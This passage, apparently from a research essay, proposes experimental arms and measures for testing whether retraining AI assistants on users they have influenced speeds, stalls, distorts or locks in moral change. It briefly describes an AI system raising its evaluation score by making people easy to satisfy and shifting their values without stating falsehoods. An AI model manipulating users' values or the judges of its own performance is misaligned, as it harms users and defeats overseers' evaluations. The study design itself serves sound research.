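This comes closer to what matters for moral progress in the demanding sense, because a population that changed its mind through evidence could pass while a deceived one could fail. Its weak point is that the person who looks back and endorses the change is the person the system has produced, so anyone left happy with their new values would pass. The condition on factual errors would catch Bob's conspiracy theories, but Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from it. A system that slowly made people crueller without telling them anything false could therefore satisfy every condition except the limit on influence.

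That limit would also hold back a change for the better. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's values already support discrimination or violence. They allow other baselines, such as a human tutor in education, but somebody has to choose which one to use.

None of these accounts supplies a neutral standard, but a test can detect a departure from the no-AI baseline without one. To report whether the departure is good, it is probably most honest to give separate verdicts based on people's starting values, the values of the no-AI population, and the values of the people the AI system influenced. The choice of standard hardly matters if the verdicts agree, but the report should tell readers if only the influenced people approve.

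### Four populations

The test would start with identical populations and give each a different assistant:

- No AI: people influence one another and learn from experience, as they do in every arm.
- Frozen: developers train an assistant once, at the start, and never update it.
- Looped: developers keep retraining the assistant on the people it has influenced.
- Reference-trained: developers retrain on the same schedule and with the same amount of data, but all of it comes from the no-AI population.

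Comparing the reference-trained arm with the no-AI arm isolates the effect of an up-to-date assistant that never learns from people it has changed. The looped and reference-trained arms differ only in whose data the assistant receives, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loop. Comparing the frozen and reference-trained arms shows the effect of letting an assistant go out of date.

Tomašev and colleagues' equations can show what such a test would find if people behaved as their model assumes. The figures below are not in their paper. They cover one user and one assistant at the default settings, with a target that either moves steadily or jumps once by 0.8. They count only the utility of the user's own actions.

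| Arm | Steps behind the moving target | Steps to regain 90% of earlier utility after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 25 |
| Frozen | about 200 after 300 steps, and growing | never |
| Looped | 40 | 50 |
| Reference-trained | about 27 | 35 |

The looped assistant puts its user 20 steps behind the no-AI user. About 7 steps come from influence alone and 13 from the loop. The loop adds so much because the looped assistant models a user it has already held back, while the reference-trained assistant models one who has moved at the normal pace.

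Leaving out the no-AI arm could reverse the conclusion. Researchers who ran only the frozen and looped arms would find that retraining the assistant on people it has influenced keeps them much closer to the target than freezing it does, and might report a speed-up. Compared with no AI, both assistants cause a stall.

Recommender research has a partial precedent for this test. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* compares recommenders that train once with ones that retrain at every step, alongside a random recommender and an ideal one that knows each user's true preferences. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, repeats this comparison to isolate the effect of the loop. But the retrained recommenders also have fresher data, and in these simulations they start training after 10 steps instead of 50. A reference-trained arm would remove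 both differences. The earlier study also keeps the simulated users' tastes fixed, so it can detect changes in behaviour but not in values.

However, the assistant in the reference-trained arm pulls people towards the no-AI population, so they look more like the baseline than they would with an assistant that had any other source of data. If the looped population ends up somewhere else, part of the difference may come from that pull.

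### What to measure

A population's values usually have many dimensions, so a single curve of support is not enough. At each date, researchers can find the point on the baseline's path closest to the population's average values and calculate two numbers. The *steps behind the baseline* are the current date minus that point's date, and are negative if the population is ahead. The *distance from the path* is how far the population's average values are from that point.

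In the made-up hen-cage example, the stalled population had 26% support in year 30. The baseline passed 26% in about year 7, so the population was 23 years behind. The distorted population had 30% support in year 45, which the baseline passed in about year 12. Measured by support alone, it would appear 33 years behind, although it was moving in the opposite direction. A second dimension, such as support for breeding hens that don't mind cages, would show that it had left the baseline's path.

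Measuring *recovery time* after a shock, as in the table above, requires a definition of utility, and therefore a view about which values suit the new conditions. The researcher chooses this definition in a simulation, but people in a real society may disagree about what counts as recovery.

The *distance between end states* measures how far each arm finishes from the no-AI arm. Runs without AI will also differ from one another by chance. If two of them typically end five percentage points apart, a five-point gap between one AI run and one no-AI run is not evidence of a distortion.

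The *spread of end states* is how far apart the runs in each arm finish when they start from different points, such as 20%, 50% and 80% support for a norm. If the spread is much wider with AI than without it, early differences are more persistent with AI. This can happen when feedback is strong enough to create several resting points.

*Diversity* needs separate figures for variety within groups and differences between them. Suppose opinions are either −1 or +1, and two equal groups are each split evenly. The variance is 1, all of it within groups. If one group then moves entirely to −1 and the other entirely to +1, the variance is still 1, but all of it is now between groups. A researcher who reported only the total variance would miss that the two groups had become completely divided.

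Finally, researchers can *withdraw the AI* from part of the population and see whether people's values move back towards the baseline. In Tomašev and colleagues' equations, the values do move back, and the extra delay in the looped arm halves about every 14 steps.

### Lineage diversity in a small tree

When people express values in words, a measure of variety has to account for how similar the ideas are. Qiu and colleagues designed lineage diversity, the tree-based score they applied to ChatGPT conversations, to do this.

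Suppose a tree has 16 concepts, four under each of four themes: animal suffering, food prices, religion and the law. To keep the arithmetic simple, size here means the number of concepts, so the whole tree has size 16. The ratio for a pair of concepts is the size of the whole tree divided by the size of the smallest branch containing both. It is 16 for two identical concepts, 4 for two different concepts under the same theme, and 1 for two concepts under different themes. The score is 1 − log(average ratio)/log(16).

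| What people talk about | Average ratio | Lineage diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 concepts equally | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Four concepts, one from each theme | 4.75 | 0.44 |
| Four concepts, all about animal suffering | 7 | 0.30 |
| One concept only | 16 | 0 |

The two middle rows each have four equally common concepts, so they have the same Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety. Lineage diversity is lower in the row where all four concern animal suffering. The top row scores below 1 because random pairs still sometimes match in such a small tree.

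The result can depend on how diversity is measured. Among GPT-3.5-turbo users, the lineage diversity of value-laden concepts rose, and so did the average difference between the topics of two conversations. But depth diversity, which depends on how high in the tree two concepts' shared branch lies, fell significantly. Qiu and colleagues describe diversity loss as a weaker condition than lock-in and a useful early sign of it.

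### The pattern each outcome would leave

The table lists what to expect from each outcome. Lock-in has its own column because it can follow either a stall or a distortion.

| Measure | Speed-up | Stall | Distortion | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps behind the baseline | Negative | Positive | Often meaningless | Keeps growing while the baseline moves |
| Distance from the baseline's path | Small | Small | Large, unless only variety is lost | Small or large |
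| Recovery after a shock | Same or faster | Slower | May settle in the wrong place | Little or none |
| End state | Same as the baseline's | Same but later, or short of it | Different, or less varied | Wherever it stopped |
| Spread across different starts | As without AI | As without AI, given enough time | Often smaller | Larger if early accidents decide |
| Diversity | As in the baseline at the same stage | As in the baseline at the same stage | Often lower | Low |
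| After the AI is withdrawn | Stays ahead until the baseline catches up | Catches up with the baseline | May return | Stays put despite new evidence |

These are tendencies, and real results could be mixed. An assistant might speed a population up for ten years and then distort its values. The distorted population in the hens example follows the baseline exactly until year 30, so a test that stopped then would not detect the distortion.

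### How single measures mislead

A speed-up can look like a loss of diversity. In year 30 of the hens example, the baseline has 50% support, so two people picked at random disagree half the time. In the speed-up, support has already reached 80%, so two people picked at random disagree only 32% of the time. The baseline reaches the same level of agreement 30 years later. Researchers should therefore compare diversity at the same stage of the change as well as on the same date.

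People who converge on a good argument also become less diverse. Tomašev and colleagues cite the diversity prediction theorem, which makes the point precisely:

(error of the average guess)² = average of individual errors² − variance of the guesses

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two people guess 6 and 14. Their squared errors average 16 and the variance of their guesses is also 16, so the average guess is right. If both then see a proof and say 10, the variance and their errors fall to 0. If both instead follow a confident adviser and say 6, the variance still falls to 0, but the average guess now has a squared error of 16. Diversity falls by the same amount in both cases, but a researcher could tell them apart by introducing a strong counterargument and seeing who changes their mind, or by asking people for their reasons.

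A small change in how researchers define a measure can also reverse a result. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) repeated the simulation of algorithmic confounding and measured how far recommenders make similar users behave alike. The original simulation paired each user with the one whose preferences the recommender estimated to be most similar, so the pairs changed whenever the recommender retrained. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true preferences, a difference of one line among hundreds of lines of code. Under the original definition, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one would, but two of them made users less alike when the pairs were based on true preferences.

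Winecoff and colleagues also point out that variety can rise for each user while falling across users. In a simulation by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations led each user to try a wider range of items but made users more like one another. An assistant might likewise introduce everyone to more moral ideas than they would have met alone, but to the same ones. To address this, Winecoff and colleagues suggest a shared set of core measures that most studies would report, plus any new ones a particular question needs.

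Agreement between users and their assistants does not show that things are going well either. In the trust trap in Tomašev and colleagues' model, a satisfaction survey would give much the same result whether users were 40 or 120 steps behind the target.

The withdrawal test can fail because of how a simulation stores people's memories. In the mathematical lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, people's own measurements stay separate from the adviser's summary, so if the adviser disappears, their next belief rests on those measurements alone. In the example where early mistakes hold a population at about 20.5%, removing the adviser in round 500 would return people to 74% at once, so by this test the lock-in is completely reversible. Real people probably can't separate what they found out for themselves from what an assistant told them years ago, so a simulation should let the two mix before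 it tests withdrawal.

Lastly, a system can raise its score by influencing the judges. If the test asks the looped population whether its values have improved, an assistant that makes people easy to satisfy will do well, as the long-horizon recommender did when judged by the preferences it had induced. Researchers can guard against this by having people from every arm judge the outcomes of every arm, without telling them which is which. This still leaves a bias towards familiar values, since people may reject a new norm only because they have never heard the argument for it. Judges from the no-AI arm should therefore hear the other population's reasons from someone other than the assistant.

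### Running the test on real systems

Outsiders could run part of this test now, using the browser extension that Qiu and colleagues propose. By surveying people every few months, they could estimate how far an assistant shifts people's values and whether those values move back when the extension stops altering the assistant's answers. They could not isolate the loop, because that requires controlling the next model's training data.

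Only a developer, or outsiders working inside one, could build the looped and reference-trained arms. They would need to train separate models on separate groups of users, link each person's conversations over time, and know when each update took effect and how much of its training signal came from users. Qiu and colleagues also think AI companies are well placed to run randomised studies on long records of use.

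An ordinary A/B test would not be enough. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) describes what goes wrong when two algorithms learn from a common pool of data. Each trains partly on behaviour that the other produced, which biases the estimated difference between them. In a test of the feedback loop, a shared pool would let influenced people's data into the reference-trained model and make the loop look weaker than it is. The paper examines three remedies:

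- Data diversion trains each algorithm only on data from its own users.
- Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups of related users to the same algorithm.
- User-corpus co-diversion splits the items as well as the users.

The looped arm needs data diversion. The reference-trained arm needs a crossed version, in which a model serves one group and learns from another. Cluster randomisation matters for moral views because people talk to their friends and family. If a test assigned individuals at random, one assistant's influence would reach the users of another. Whole towns or regions would be better units to randomise, though a developer would have far fewer of them and could detect only larger effects.

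The no-AI arm would be an approximation, because developers can withhold only their own assistant. The test would therefore measure the effect of one assistant in a world that already has many, which is narrower than the effect of AI on moral change.

Asking people about their values can change their answers too. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate. Every arm should get the same questions at the same times, except for a randomly chosen group in each arm that answers only at the end. Comparing that group's answers with the final answers of the rest of the arm would show how much the repeated surveys changed people.

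Such a study would also be slow, since ten cycles of the loop would take about two years at one update every ten weeks, as with GPT-4o. That might be long enough to measure the loop's strength for use in a simulation, but it would cover only a small part of a moral change that takes decades.
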